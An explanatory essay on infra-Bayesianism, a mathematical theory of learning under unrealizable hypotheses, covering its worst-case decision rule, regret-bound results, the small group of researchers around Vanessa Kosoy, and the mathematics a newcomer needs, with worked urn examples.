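# Why so few researchers work on infra-Bayesianism

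## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what does research on it consist of?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the whole world. It replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian statistics with a set of distributions, or a generalisation of such a set, and the agent judges each course of action by its worst case. Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy introduced the theory in August 2020 in a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong. Kosoy developed it as part of a larger programme to give AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, a mathematical foundation.

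### Why ordinary Bayesian guarantees fail

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. The learner assigns each hypothesis a weight, called its prior probability, and every observation shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. The learner takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted average of the hypotheses.

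If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner's predictions provably converge to what actually happens. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. Nonrealizability means that the true environment is not among the hypotheses the learner can consider, so the convergence theorems no longer apply. In March 2021, Kosoy told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that some guarantees still hold if the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. She thought this assumption was far too strong for the real world, where the interesting things happen before anything settles.

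An agent inside the world it is learning about cannot avoid nonrealizability. It has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent itself, but the world contains the agent and possibly other, more complex agents. Self-reference also causes nonrealizability, because an agent that received an exact prediction of its own next action could do the opposite. If two learners, Alice and Bob, tried to simulate each other, Alice would have to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and the simulation would never end. Kosoy treats Newcomb's problem as another case. In that thought experiment, a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on what it forecasts the player will choose, and a player whom the predictor can simulate cannot simulate the predictor in return.

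A nearly correct list of hypotheses does not guarantee nearly correct beliefs. Kosoy's usual example is an endless stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered ones follow nothing the learner can work out. Each of the learner's hypotheses is a probability distribution over the whole stream, so it must predict the odd bits too, and all of those predictions are wrong. A hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits can then gain weight over one that is right about them, because it fits the odd bits less badly. Kosoy said in Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a second interview from April 2022, that the learner may fail to converge even on the part of the world that behaves regularly.

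### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that don't predict everything. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one uncertain belief. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is zero" is the set of all distributions that give this pattern probability one. The set allows for every possible behaviour of the odd bits, computable or not, so the agent does not have to guess which one is real.

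Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi named them, and Peter Walley built a general theory of "imprecise probability" around them. Kosoy and Appel connected this work to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

A quantity no longer has one expected value once the belief is a set. It has a range, and the lower expectation is the bottom of that range: the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives to the quantity. For a credal set C and a reward f,

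lower expectation of f = the minimum, over every distribution P in C, of the expected value of f under P.

An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy (a plan that fixes an action for every situation) with the highest lower expectation of reward. Mathematically, this is a game against an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, who sees the policy and then picks the worst distribution the set allows. Murphy represents caution about whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and the real environment doesn't have to contain anyone hostile.

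In a small example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Bet A pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow, and bet B pays 1 if it is black or yellow. Every distribution in the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 minus that of black.

- The worst case for bet A is an urn with no yellow balls, in which only the 30 red ones win. Its lower expectation is 1/3.
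- Bet B wins on 60 balls out of 90 however they divide between black and yellow. Its lower expectation is 2/3.

An agent that follows the worst-case rule therefore takes bet B. A Bayesian who expects more than 30 black balls would make the same choice. If both are then offered a choice between a bet on red alone and a bet on black alone, the lower expectations are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the worst-case rule favours red. A Bayesian would strictly prefer red only if they expected fewer than 30 black balls, so no single probability distribution supports both preferences.

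People do show this kind of preference. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem) analyses a related puzzle, the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Subjects usually put a lower price on a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. A Bayesian's prices for red and black must add up to $100, so they cannot both be below $50. If an agent instead believes that the chance of red is between 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t, then under the worst-case rule it prices each bet at 100 × (1/2 − t) dollars, which is below $50.

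Filan asked why the agent shouldn't just average over the set and remain Bayesian. Kosoy answered that any average is again a single distribution, with a definite prediction for every odd bit, so the original problem returns. If the agent keeps the set, it gets at least the guaranteed value as long as the true environment lies somewhere inside the set.

The agent starts with many credal sets and a prior over them, much as a Bayesian starts with many distributions. If the world has a property that one of these sets describes, the agent can learn this and exploit it, and then plans for the worst only over what the property leaves open. This keeps worst-case planning from paralysing the agent, as it would with a single credal set that covered every possibility. The guaranteed value is a minimum, and the agent can expect to do better in an environment that isn't adversarial.

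### What an infradistribution adds

Credal sets are enough for an agent that fixes its entire plan in advance. But if an agent revises its beliefs as it goes, updating each distribution in the set separately can lead it to reject the plan it originally judged best. The founding post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by Diffractor and Vanessa, therefore attaches extra data to each distribution.

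The resulting object, an a-measure, is a scaled probability measure plus a constant. The scale factor records how likely the agent was, beforehand, to end up in its present situation, and the constant records value from branches that observation has ruled out. An infradistribution is a suitable set of a-measures, which the agent evaluates as before, by the member that gives the lowest value. The *infra-Bayesianism* page on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. Some of the later work, including the regret results below, needs only credal sets.

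### What a typical result looks like

Much of the research aims to prove regret bounds, which limit how much reward a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark. In classical theory, the benchmark is usually the reward available to someone who knew the true environment from the start. An infra-Bayesian learner doesn't have the true environment on its list of hypotheses, so its benchmark is the reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the correct credal sets but not which distributions Murphy would pick from them.

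The simplest setting is the bandit, a problem of repeated choice among options, which the literature calls "arms" after the levers of slot machines. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, set out the version in which each hypothesis only partly specifies the outcomes. An adversary first fixes a true hypothesis, which assigns a credal set of outcomes to every arm, and hides it from the learner. In each round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it and collects the reward. Let V be the highest lower expectation that any arm has under the true hypothesis. Then

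regret after T rounds = T × V − the learner's expected total reward.

A typical theorem bounds an algorithm's regret over T rounds by a constant times √T, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret grows only about tenfold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. In the long run, the learner does about as well per round as if it had known the right hypothesis from the start.

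Kosoy's thesis applies such a theorem to traffic lights in a toy city. Two roads run from a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day an algorithm sets the lengths of the red and green lights. The expected total number of leisure trips is an unknown constant, but the split between beach and cinema varies with the weather, the films showing and the light settings. Standard "stochastic" bandit methods assume that each option has a fixed distribution of rewards, which is false here. "Adversarial" methods allow change but require the reward to depend on the settings in a regular way, and drivers may switch routes abruptly when the length of a red light passes some threshold. Kosoy's algorithm still achieves regret of about √N over N days, measured against the best light settings for the worst driver behaviour that the model permits.

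That last qualification makes Kosoy's benchmark weaker, as she concedes, than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. A good reason to accept the weaker benchmark is that no algorithm can meet the stronger one in some reinforcement learning problems of this kind. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites an earlier proof that, in those problems, regret against the hindsight benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

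Progress consists of better bounds, wider settings or faster algorithms, but rarely all three at once. Appel and Kosoy extended the analysis from bandits to a framework that includes reinforcement learning in episodes. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they improved the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T when T is large. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether a fast one exists. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm with √T regret for one special class of bandits with linear structure. They also proved that several small generalisations of this class are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

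### The programme behind the theory

These theorems belong to the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme to build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment, which she first described in 2018. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) complained that people often conflate the agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it.

The agenda starts from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones and maximises expected reward. Kosoy arranges the open problems around what is missing from this picture:

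- AIXI is uncomputable, while real agents have limited computing power.
- It carries no guarantee of good performance in any particular environment. Nonrealizability is one obstacle to such guarantees. Others are traps, meaning mistakes that nobody can reverse, and environments that are short to describe but very slow to learn, such as a terminal that demands a long password.
- Its goals concern only its own observations, whereas people also value things they never see.
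- It measures the simplicity of a hypothesis from its own point of view, unlike a physicist, who looks for simple laws of the universe.
- A theory of ideal agents does not explain how to recognise the imperfect agents that actually exist, humans included, or how to infer what they want.

Kosoy argues that this theory would let researchers prove that a design is aligned within a stated model, or at least formulate precise conjectures, as cryptographers do. The remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions. In a beginners' interview with Will Petillo, she added that extrapolating experimental trends without a theory is unsafe, because a system's behaviour may change abruptly outside the measured range. She also argues that an AI that lacks some fundamental aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AI, and that an AI that has this aspect without anyone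 understanding it is probably misaligned. This is a general reason to study agency, and she does not promise a direct application for each subproblem.

### How the work proceeds

The daily work is mostly pencil-and-paper mathematics. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she alternates between translating an informal problem into a mathematical one and trying to solve the result. When a model leads to conclusions that make no sense for its intended use, she changes its assumptions. Sometimes playing with the mathematics suggests a better way to think about the informal problem.

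She begins with the most simplistic model that is "not meaningless", making the strongest simplifying assumptions she can think of that still leave something nontrivial to prove. She then removes the assumptions step by step. Eventually she has to merge lines of work that she had separated for convenience.

Progress on regret bounds can be slow. In March 2021 Kosoy expected that a first paper would cover the basics of the formalism and prove regret bounds for something like bandits. Her thesis on bandits is dated May 2024. In it, she hoped later work would extend the framework to reinforcement learning, where the state of the environment persists from one step to the next. Appel and Kosoy made some progress on that extension in 2025. Kosoy and Pathak then returned to bandits and narrowed the setting again, this time to find out what a computer could handle in reasonable time.

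Other strands were less developed when Kosoy discussed them. In late 2021 she and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent describes the universe from the outside and then looks for where its own program is running. By April 2022 they had ideas for guarantees about such agents but had not proved any.

Research on infra-Bayesianism has involved very little experimentation. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the existing work as mostly theoretical and present the first proof-of-concept implementation. Their agent handles simple decision problems with a finite number of outcomes and no persistent state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, which can't be reduced to probabilities, and it chose the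 more profitable option in Newcomb's problem. The problems are tiny, but this is a useful check that the definitions can be implemented on a computer.

### A theory with several names

A search for "infra-Bayesian" misses some of this work. Kosoy's thesis has "imprecise" in its title, and her 2025 and 2026 papers with Appel and with Pathak have "robust" in theirs. Kosoy and Pathak state that "robust bandits" is a later name for imprecise bandits. The basic objects have also been renamed. A credal set was called a "crisp infradistribution" in the early forum posts and is called an "imprecise belief" in Appel and Kosoy's paper.

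Posts on the forum used the old name for longer. *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* appeared on 10 May 2024, the date on the thesis, and *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* followed in April 2025, the month Appel and Kosoy's paper came out. Anyone counting papers or authors has to search under all three names. Searching for "robust" also returns a separate literature on robust Markov decision processes, much of which concerns agents that train in a simulator and then act in the physical world.

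## Who works on it, and how much depends on one person?

Two or three people at a time have worked on infra-Bayesianism, or on the learning-theoretic agenda around it, as their main paid job. As far as public records show, only four people have held such a job. At least seventeen others have written a research paper or technical post on it, but fifteen of them are coauthors of a single paper. Kosoy set the direction of most of the research and is an author of four of the five papers.

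### Core researchers

Here, a core researcher means someone paid to work mainly on infra-Bayesianism or the surrounding agenda. The clearest source for the number of core researchers is *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated appeal on the fundraising site Manifund, which was online by March 2026. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which Kosoy leads, then consisted of her and Alexander Appel, and she wanted to hire a third researcher.

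By October 2026 there was probably a third researcher, Vinayak Pathak. In their paper on robust bandits from that month, he and Kosoy give CORAL as his only affiliation. His start date is unclear, but the paper grew out of "a few months of research", so he was probably at work by the middle of the year.

Gergely Szucs held a similar post earlier. In its update on the second half of 2023, ALTER (the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli charity that supports the agenda) announced that a new project in the United States had hired him. AshGro, which handles money and contracts for projects without their own legal entity, sponsored the project. Its fundraising page calls it the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, so it shares the charity's initials. At the time, Szucs was finishing some work on infra-Bayesian physicalism and planned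 to move on to regret bounds for reinforcement learning. In mid-2025, ALTER (2025) reported that he had decided to leave and pursue other interests.

Kosoy's position has changed several times while her research stayed the same. The introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, her beginners' interview with Petillo for Guardians of Alignment, describes her as an independent researcher, supported at the time by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. In 2024 she became an employee of ALTER to work on a programme of ARIA, a British government research funder. By mid-2025 her team had become a separate organisation, although ALTER still helped with its administration. On her LessWrong profile, she says she is also a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and that her doctoral research and her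 work for CORAL and ALTER "are one and the same".

Appel's start as a paid researcher is harder to date. He wrote the founding posts with Kosoy in 2020, and only the two of them have kept working on the theory since then.

Four people in six years is a very small number, and it still overstates the labour that goes into infra-Bayesianism itself. Kosoy's appeal lists three main areas of work for CORAL:

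- Compositional learning theory asks how a learning algorithm can exploit the way real-world regularities combine out of simpler ones. Kosoy hopes it will show how learners can get by with exponentially less data and computation.
- The study of metacognitive agents extends reinforcement learning theory to agents that reason about their own reasoning, and to environments with irreversible mistakes.
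- The work on multiple agents uses infra-Bayesianism to get around the "grain of truth" problem, in which two players cannot both have a correct hypothesis about each other.

Only the last of these descriptions mentions infra-Bayesianism. ALTER's mid-2025 update also lists both Kosoy and Appel as working on compositional learning theory. Someone working full-time on the agenda may therefore spend only part of that time on infra-Bayesianism, and no public source gives the split.

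### Authors and programme participants

In this count, an author is someone who has written at least one research paper or technical post on infra-Bayesianism or a close relative, but has no core job. Two of the seventeen authors appear in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of research agendas. Brittany Gelb wrote an explanation of why Bayesianism is inadequate for alignment, and Marcus Ogren wrote *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The other fifteen, Aryal and colleagues, wrote the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent together. Fourteen of them were participants in SPAR, a mentored research programme, and the fifteenth was their mentor, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago.

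Seventeen is a minimum, because the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, also lists posts on "infra-Bayesian haggling" and on the time complexity of string machines without naming who wrote them. A fuller search of the forums would add a few names but is unlikely to change the finding that most contributors have written one thing.

Programme participants are people who took part in training or mentorship on the agenda, whether or not they published anything. The fourteen from SPAR belong here too, as do these:

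- Kosoy taught a group of scholars in the winter 2024 cohort of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.
- In 2025 she mentored Matthias Mayer at PIBBSS, a research fellowship.
- Szucs and Alex Flint co-organised a lecture course on statistical learning theory. Kosoy recommends the recordings to people who want to do research on the agenda but lack the background.

No public list shows everyone who attended, so a total would be a guess. Some people also fit none of these descriptions. Jean-Marie Droz, for example, was working with Kosoy in 2025 on "ambidistributions", a related mathematical object, but had no known position at CORAL and no known paper on the subject.

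Many more people have expressed interest in this kind of work than these numbers include. ALTER reported around the start of 2024 that well over 100 people had joined a list of people interested in mathematical AI alignment. That subject is much broader than infra-Bayesianism, and filling in a form takes little effort. Still, the list shows that the small number of researchers can't be due only to nobody having heard of this kind of work.

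### Who writes the papers

Searches under all three of the theory's names turn up four research papers since 2020. A fifth, Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), is closely related. It studies a learner that may answer a question with several labels at once. The answer counts as correct if it includes the right label and excludes every label that the true hypothesis rules out. Each hypothesis can allow several labels for the same question, much as a credal set leaves parts of the world unspecified. Kosoy proves that for every class of hypotheses, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes over N questions is constant, grows like √N, or is as large as N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

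| Paper | Date | Authors | Kosoy or Appel an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | May 2024 | Kosoy | Yes |
| *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | April 2025 | Appel and Kosoy | Yes |
| *Ambiguous Online Learning* | June 2025 | Kosoy | Yes |
| *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* | May 2026 | Aryal and colleagues (15 authors) | No |
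| *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* | October 2026 | Kosoy and Pathak | Yes |

Kosoy or Appel is an author of four of the five papers, and Kosoy is an author of all four. Without *Ambiguous Online Learning*, the share is three out of four. Kosoy is also an author of every paper in the table whose main result is a new bound on regret or mistakes. Fifteen of the eighteen different authors come from the same paper, so the total is weak evidence of even a small research community.

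The table understates Appel's part. Between 2020 and 2024 the research came out as forum posts, and Appel wrote much of the technical foundation there. The SPAR group's program depends on that work. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, which no computer can store one by one. Aryal and colleagues use a result from a 2020 post by Appel, which shows that only the "minimal points" of the set can affect a lower expectation. They store only the corners of that smaller set, as one might store a polygon by its corners. The update rule never creates new corners, so the list stays finite as the agent learns.

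Appel was also first author of the 2025 paper on regret bounds and presented it at COLT, a conference on learning theory. He is the only person besides Kosoy who has contributed to both the founding work and the recent theorems.

### Outside estimates of the headcount

The annual *Shallow review* estimates how many full-time equivalents work on each agenda, counting two half-time researchers as one. For the learning-theoretic agenda, it gave 2 in 2023 and 3 in both 2024 and 2025. These figures closely match a count by name: Kosoy and Appel, plus Szucs from late 2023 until about mid-2025.

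For comparison, the 2025 edition gives 50–100 for sparse coding, a method for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. It gives 1–10 for natural abstractions, a theoretical agenda about whether different minds arrive at the same concepts.

None of these numbers is precise. Arb Research warn that they are specialists in almost none of the fields and spent only about two hours on each entry. Their 2025 entry for the learning-theoretic agenda still lists Szucs, who had announced his departure months earlier. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* estimated 1–10 people in its entry for Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, a small agent-foundations group. He corrected the entry in a comment, putting the year's average at 2.

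Errors of that size matter when comparing small agendas with each other, but they are too small to close the gap with sparse coding. Even if the learning-theoretic agenda had 6 people and sparse coding only 25, sparse coding would still have about four times as many.

The comparison with natural abstractions is more useful for explaining the shortage. In the theory section of the 2025 edition, every agenda with a listed number of people has ten or fewer. So a good part of the shortage reflects how few people work on alignment theory at all. Causes specific to infra-Bayesianism, such as its mathematics or its reliance on Kosoy, need to explain only the difference between about three people and perhaps five or ten.

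### How the dependence on Kosoy works

Kosoy sets most of the problems. She wrote the agenda, and she ended her thesis on bandits with a list of questions that her main theorem left open. The theorem bounds regret only on average, and only for a learner that knows the number of rounds in advance. One of the parameters in the bound may be unnecessary. In a special case, the bound grows with D², where D is a parameter of the problem, although earlier work had achieved growth proportional to D.

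Both later theory papers start from the thesis, and Kosoy is an author of both. The 2025 paper with Appel takes up the extension to reinforcement learning that she suggested there, and the 2026 paper with Pathak takes up her question of when a low-regret algorithm could run efficiently.

Someone also has to judge which answers are worth having. A proof can show that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture the informal problem about agents that prompted them. Kosoy makes that judgement for her own work when she discards a model whose conclusions make no sense. She also has the formal authority to make it for the group. ALTER (2024) names her as principal investigator (the person answerable for the research) on the ARIA project and as manager of the team in the United States.

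Supervision also depends on her. She plans for her group to find and train a recruit for the new CORAL post, then write papers with them. She has also mentored in at least two outside programmes while doing her own doctorate. Her doctoral supervisor, Moran, is an established learning theorist and does oversee the work. But his role is to supervise a thesis, and nothing in the public record suggests he would take over the programme.

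Some of the knowledge is also hard to get except from Kosoy. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls her "a deep fountain of knowledge" but says its writer had trouble following parts of her point of view, and attributes some of this to pedagogy. A note on the same page discusses one of her proposals, in which a learning agent consults a human. Kosoy had explained to the note's writer that one version avoids a particular difficulty because it relies on the human as an oracle for expected utility. A reader without access to her would have had to work that out alone.

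Depending on one person is a less serious problem for the older ideas, which have been written up at length. By LessWrong's estimates, Kosoy's 2023 account of the agenda takes 56 minutes to read, and her main post on infra-Bayesian physicalism takes 42, with another 46 for the proofs. She has since added a reading list and recorded lectures. Much less has been published about the newer directions. Her Manifund appeal covers compositional learning theory and metacognitive agents in a few sentences each, and Appel is the only other person known to be working with her on compositional learning theory.

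### What would stop without Kosoy

The theorems don't depend on one person because their proofs are public, and an outside mathematician could work on the questions the bandit papers leave open. Appel could probably continue the work on regret bounds, and Pathak, the corresponding author of the 2026 paper, could continue the work on computational efficiency.

The group has already lost one member, Szucs, but others have worked on his subject. He had tentatively planned to study regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, possibly using "decision-estimation coefficients", an existing tool for measuring how hard a decision problem is to learn. Appel and Kosoy published on that subject in April 2025, a few months before ALTER reported that Szucs was leaving.

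Losing Kosoy would be different, because she combines the agenda's strands, and the public record shows no one else, except perhaps Appel, with the knowledge to do so. Her current candidate for a provably effective alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, draws on several of those strands. Recruitment and training would probably stop too. The group might also lose its funding, which runs to about the end of 2027 and which ALTER (2026) describes as support for Kosoy's work and her research team. Infra-Bayesianism would most likely continue as a small topic in learning theory, while the attempt to build a theory of alignment on it would stall.

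AI tools may change which kind of help the group needs most. Kosoy and Pathak report in their AI-use disclosure that they mostly proved the hardness results and a T^(2/3) regret bound themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their accumulated notes, then improved the bound to √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Models also drafted the appendix proofs over many rounds of feedback. If a model can supply the stronger proof once two people have framed the problem, a shortage of people who can write proofs matters less. But the choice of problem came from Kosoy's thesis, so for now this kind of help doesn't reduce the group's dependence on her judgement.

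### The case for concentration

Having one person in charge has advantages at this stage. Kosoy's thesis, the paper with Appel and the paper with Pathak all measure regret against the same worst-case benchmark, so each can use or sharpen the previous one's results. Independent groups might well have chosen different benchmarks, and someone would then have had to work out how their theorems were related.

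The standard of evidence is also consistent, because a direction counts as successful when it yields a theorem. Kosoy's method is to split a hard problem into simplified lines of work and merge them later, which requires someone who remembers why each simplification was made.

This arrangement isn't unusual. The 2025 *Shallow review* lists a single researcher, Steve Byrnes, under "brain-like AGI safety", which is research into how the brain produces social and moral instincts. New research programmes often begin with one person who understands how the ideas fit together.

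Relying so heavily on Kosoy is a reasonable way to develop a coherent theory, but it leaves the work with little outside scrutiny. If she has misjudged which problems matter, very few people know the work well enough to notice. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Shallow review* each list one critique of the agenda, both times by David Matolcsi. The arrangement also makes it hard to train more researchers, because those who need Kosoy's guidance take time from her own research.

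### Teaching without Kosoy

There are some signs of a second generation of researchers. Szucs and Flint's course taught the background in learning theory that newcomers lack, but the organisers later said they had no plans to repeat it, and Szucs has since left. Ogren's post develops infra-Bayesian physicalism, but he is Kosoy's spouse and edited her recorded lectures, so his work is weak evidence that outsiders can enter the field.

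The SPAR project is better evidence. Rapoport mentored the group, Kairos and SPAR provided all the money and logistical support, and neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author. The participants came from universities in several countries. Aryal and colleagues cite two of Gelb's explanatory pieces alongside Kosoy and Appel's original work for their account of the theory, so one newcomer's writing was already helping the next group.

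They also had to decide how a program should store an infradistribution, and they checked that their agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian one when there is no Knightian uncertainty. This is good evidence that people can learn and use the theory without Kosoy's supervision. It is weaker evidence that they can extend it, since the group implemented existing mathematics for small problems. A new regret bound from researchers outside CORAL, on a question Kosoy had not posed, would be much stronger evidence, but none of the five papers contains one.

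## How much mathematics must a newcomer learn?

How much mathematics a newcomer needs depends on what they want to do. Applying the worst-case rule to a small problem requires fractions and averages. Reading the original posts requires four subjects from the later years of a mathematics degree. Proving new results also requires knowledge of learning theory. However, some recent work uses much less abstract mathematics than the original posts.

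### What the original posts assume

In March 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski advertised for someone who could explain the theory better. His post, *[Closed] Job Offering*, required applicants to be able to fully understand the mathematics. It listed four main fields and called a background in reinforcement learning theory a bonus.

- **Topology** is the study of limits and closeness. The posts use it to say when two environments are nearly the same and to make sure that a worst case exists. Mathematics degrees usually teach it in the second or third year.
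- **Measure theory** assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, including infinite sets. It is usually a third-year course, and graduate programmes in statistics and economics often teach it too.
- **Functional analysis** is roughly linear algebra in infinitely many dimensions, where a single "vector" can be a whole function. The posts use it to treat reward functions and probability measures as points in such spaces. Many students meet it in their final year or in a master's degree.
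- **Convex analysis** deals with convex sets, such as credal sets and infradistributions, and with functions of a matching shape. Mathematics departments often teach the subject as part of an option in optimisation.

A mathematics degree does not guarantee all of this. For example, the Hahn–Banach theorem is a basic tool for showing that a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from a point outside it. *The Hahn-Banach Theorem* (BJG, 2011) notes that Cambridge's final-year undergraduate course in linear analysis did not include it. Some economists do learn the theorem. *Separation and the Hahn–Banach theorem* (Border, 2019), a set of notes for an economics course, covers it.

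The original posts explain functional analysis as they go but assume the reader knows topology and linear algebra. A mathematics graduate could therefore start reading fairly soon. Someone with a degree in computer science or physics would probably need to learn two or three of the four subjects first.

### Kosoy's reading list

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) is much longer. It contains fifteen books, not counting alternatives and bonus material, and Kosoy marks the most important chapters in twelve of them. She doesn't say what each field is for, but the published research suggests the uses below.

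| Field | Likely use in the agenda | Where a degree usually covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational complexity | Finding out which learning problems a computer can solve in reasonable time | Third year or master's, computer science |
| Lambda calculus and tree automata | Describing programs and structured hypotheses | Options in computer science |
| Functional analysis and probability | Defining infradistributions, and controlling random error in regret bounds | Third year or master's, mathematics |
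| Information theory | Measuring how much an observation tells a learner | Master's, engineering or mathematics |
| Game theory | Analysing the contest with Murphy, and problems with several agents | Options in mathematics or economics |
| Category theory | Describing how mathematical structures fit together | Master's, mathematics |
| Bandits, Markov decision processes and learning theory | Proving regret bounds | Master's or doctoral courses in machine learning |

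The list also has a section on reinforcement learning theory, with a video course and six research papers published between 2005 and 2023. Few taught degrees reach that level. The newest paper is about decision-estimation coefficients, which Appel and Kosoy used to derive their 2025 regret bounds.

The list covers the whole agenda, so it includes more than infra-Bayesianism alone requires. A newcomer working on robust bandits could skip lambda calculus, tree automata and category theory. Kosoy calls the list flawed and says she hasn't read every book on it from cover to cover. But she uses it with the scholars she teaches at MATS, so it is a fair guide to what she wants a contributor to know eventually.

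### The urn after an observation

The more advanced mathematics exists because of a problem that arises even with three colours. In the earlier urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, bet B (black or yellow) scores 2/3 under the worst-case rule, while bet A (red or yellow) scores 1/3.

Suppose someone draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow, and lets the agent change its bet. Before the announcement, each distribution in the credal set assigns probability 1/3 to red, p to black and 2/3 − p to yellow, where p can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

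The obvious way to update is to condition each distribution separately. The agent deletes yellow from each one and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

1. The probability of "not yellow" was 1/3 + p.
2. Red now has probability (1/3) / (1/3 + p). This is smallest when p = 2/3, where it equals 1/3.
3. Black now has probability p / (1/3 + p). This is smallest when p = 0, where it equals 0.
4. Bet A can now win only on red, so its lower expectation is 1/3. Bet B can win only on black, so its lower expectation is 0.

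The agent therefore switches from B to A, even though it knew beforehand that it might hear "not yellow" and its best plan was to keep B if it did. An update rule is dynamically consistent if it never makes an agent abandon an optimal plan in this way, so conditioning every distribution separately is not dynamically consistent.

Conditioning gives Murphy too much freedom. Before the draw, an urn with no black balls did not lower B's chance of winning, because such an urn has 60 yellow balls and B wins on those. Once the agent deletes yellow and rescales, it ignores the wins on yellow that made up for the missing black balls, and Murphy can pick that urn without penalty.

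The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of the compensation. Aryal and colleagues write the rule, before a final rescaling, as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is its scale factor, and b is the constant paired with the scaled distribution to form an a-measure. L equals 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The function g is the reward the agent would have received on the outcomes it has now ruled out, and μ((1 − L)g) is the expected value of that reward under μ.

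1. Before the announcement, each distribution has scale λ = 1 and constant b = 0.
2. L is 1 for red and black and 0 for yellow. The restricted measure λμL therefore keeps 1/3 on red and p on black, and the agent does not rescale them yet.
3. Both bets pay 1 on yellow, so g = 1 there. The yellow branch was worth (2/3 − p) × 1, and the constant rises from 0 to 2/3 − p.
4. Bet A is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p. The worst case is p = 2/3, which gives 1/3.
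5. Bet B is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3, whatever p is.

B still has the higher value, 2/3 to 1/3. The final rescaling makes a guaranteed reward of 0 worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 worth 1. Both are already true in this example, so the numbers don't change.

The 2/3 is the value the agent assigned to the whole plan before the draw, not a forecast of what B will pay now that yellow is ruled out. Someone who cares only about the worst case from now on could reasonably prefer A. An infra-Bayesian agent follows the plan because its guarantee applies to whole policies, and it would lose that guarantee if it abandoned its policy halfway.

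The updated belief also depends on what was at stake, which never happens with Bayesian beliefs. If the choice is instead between a bet on red alone and a bet on black alone, yellow pays nothing and g = 0. The constant then stays at 0, and before rescaling the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0. The agent therefore still prefers red to black after the announcement, whereas in the previous case, with the same urn and the same announcement, it favoured black over red.

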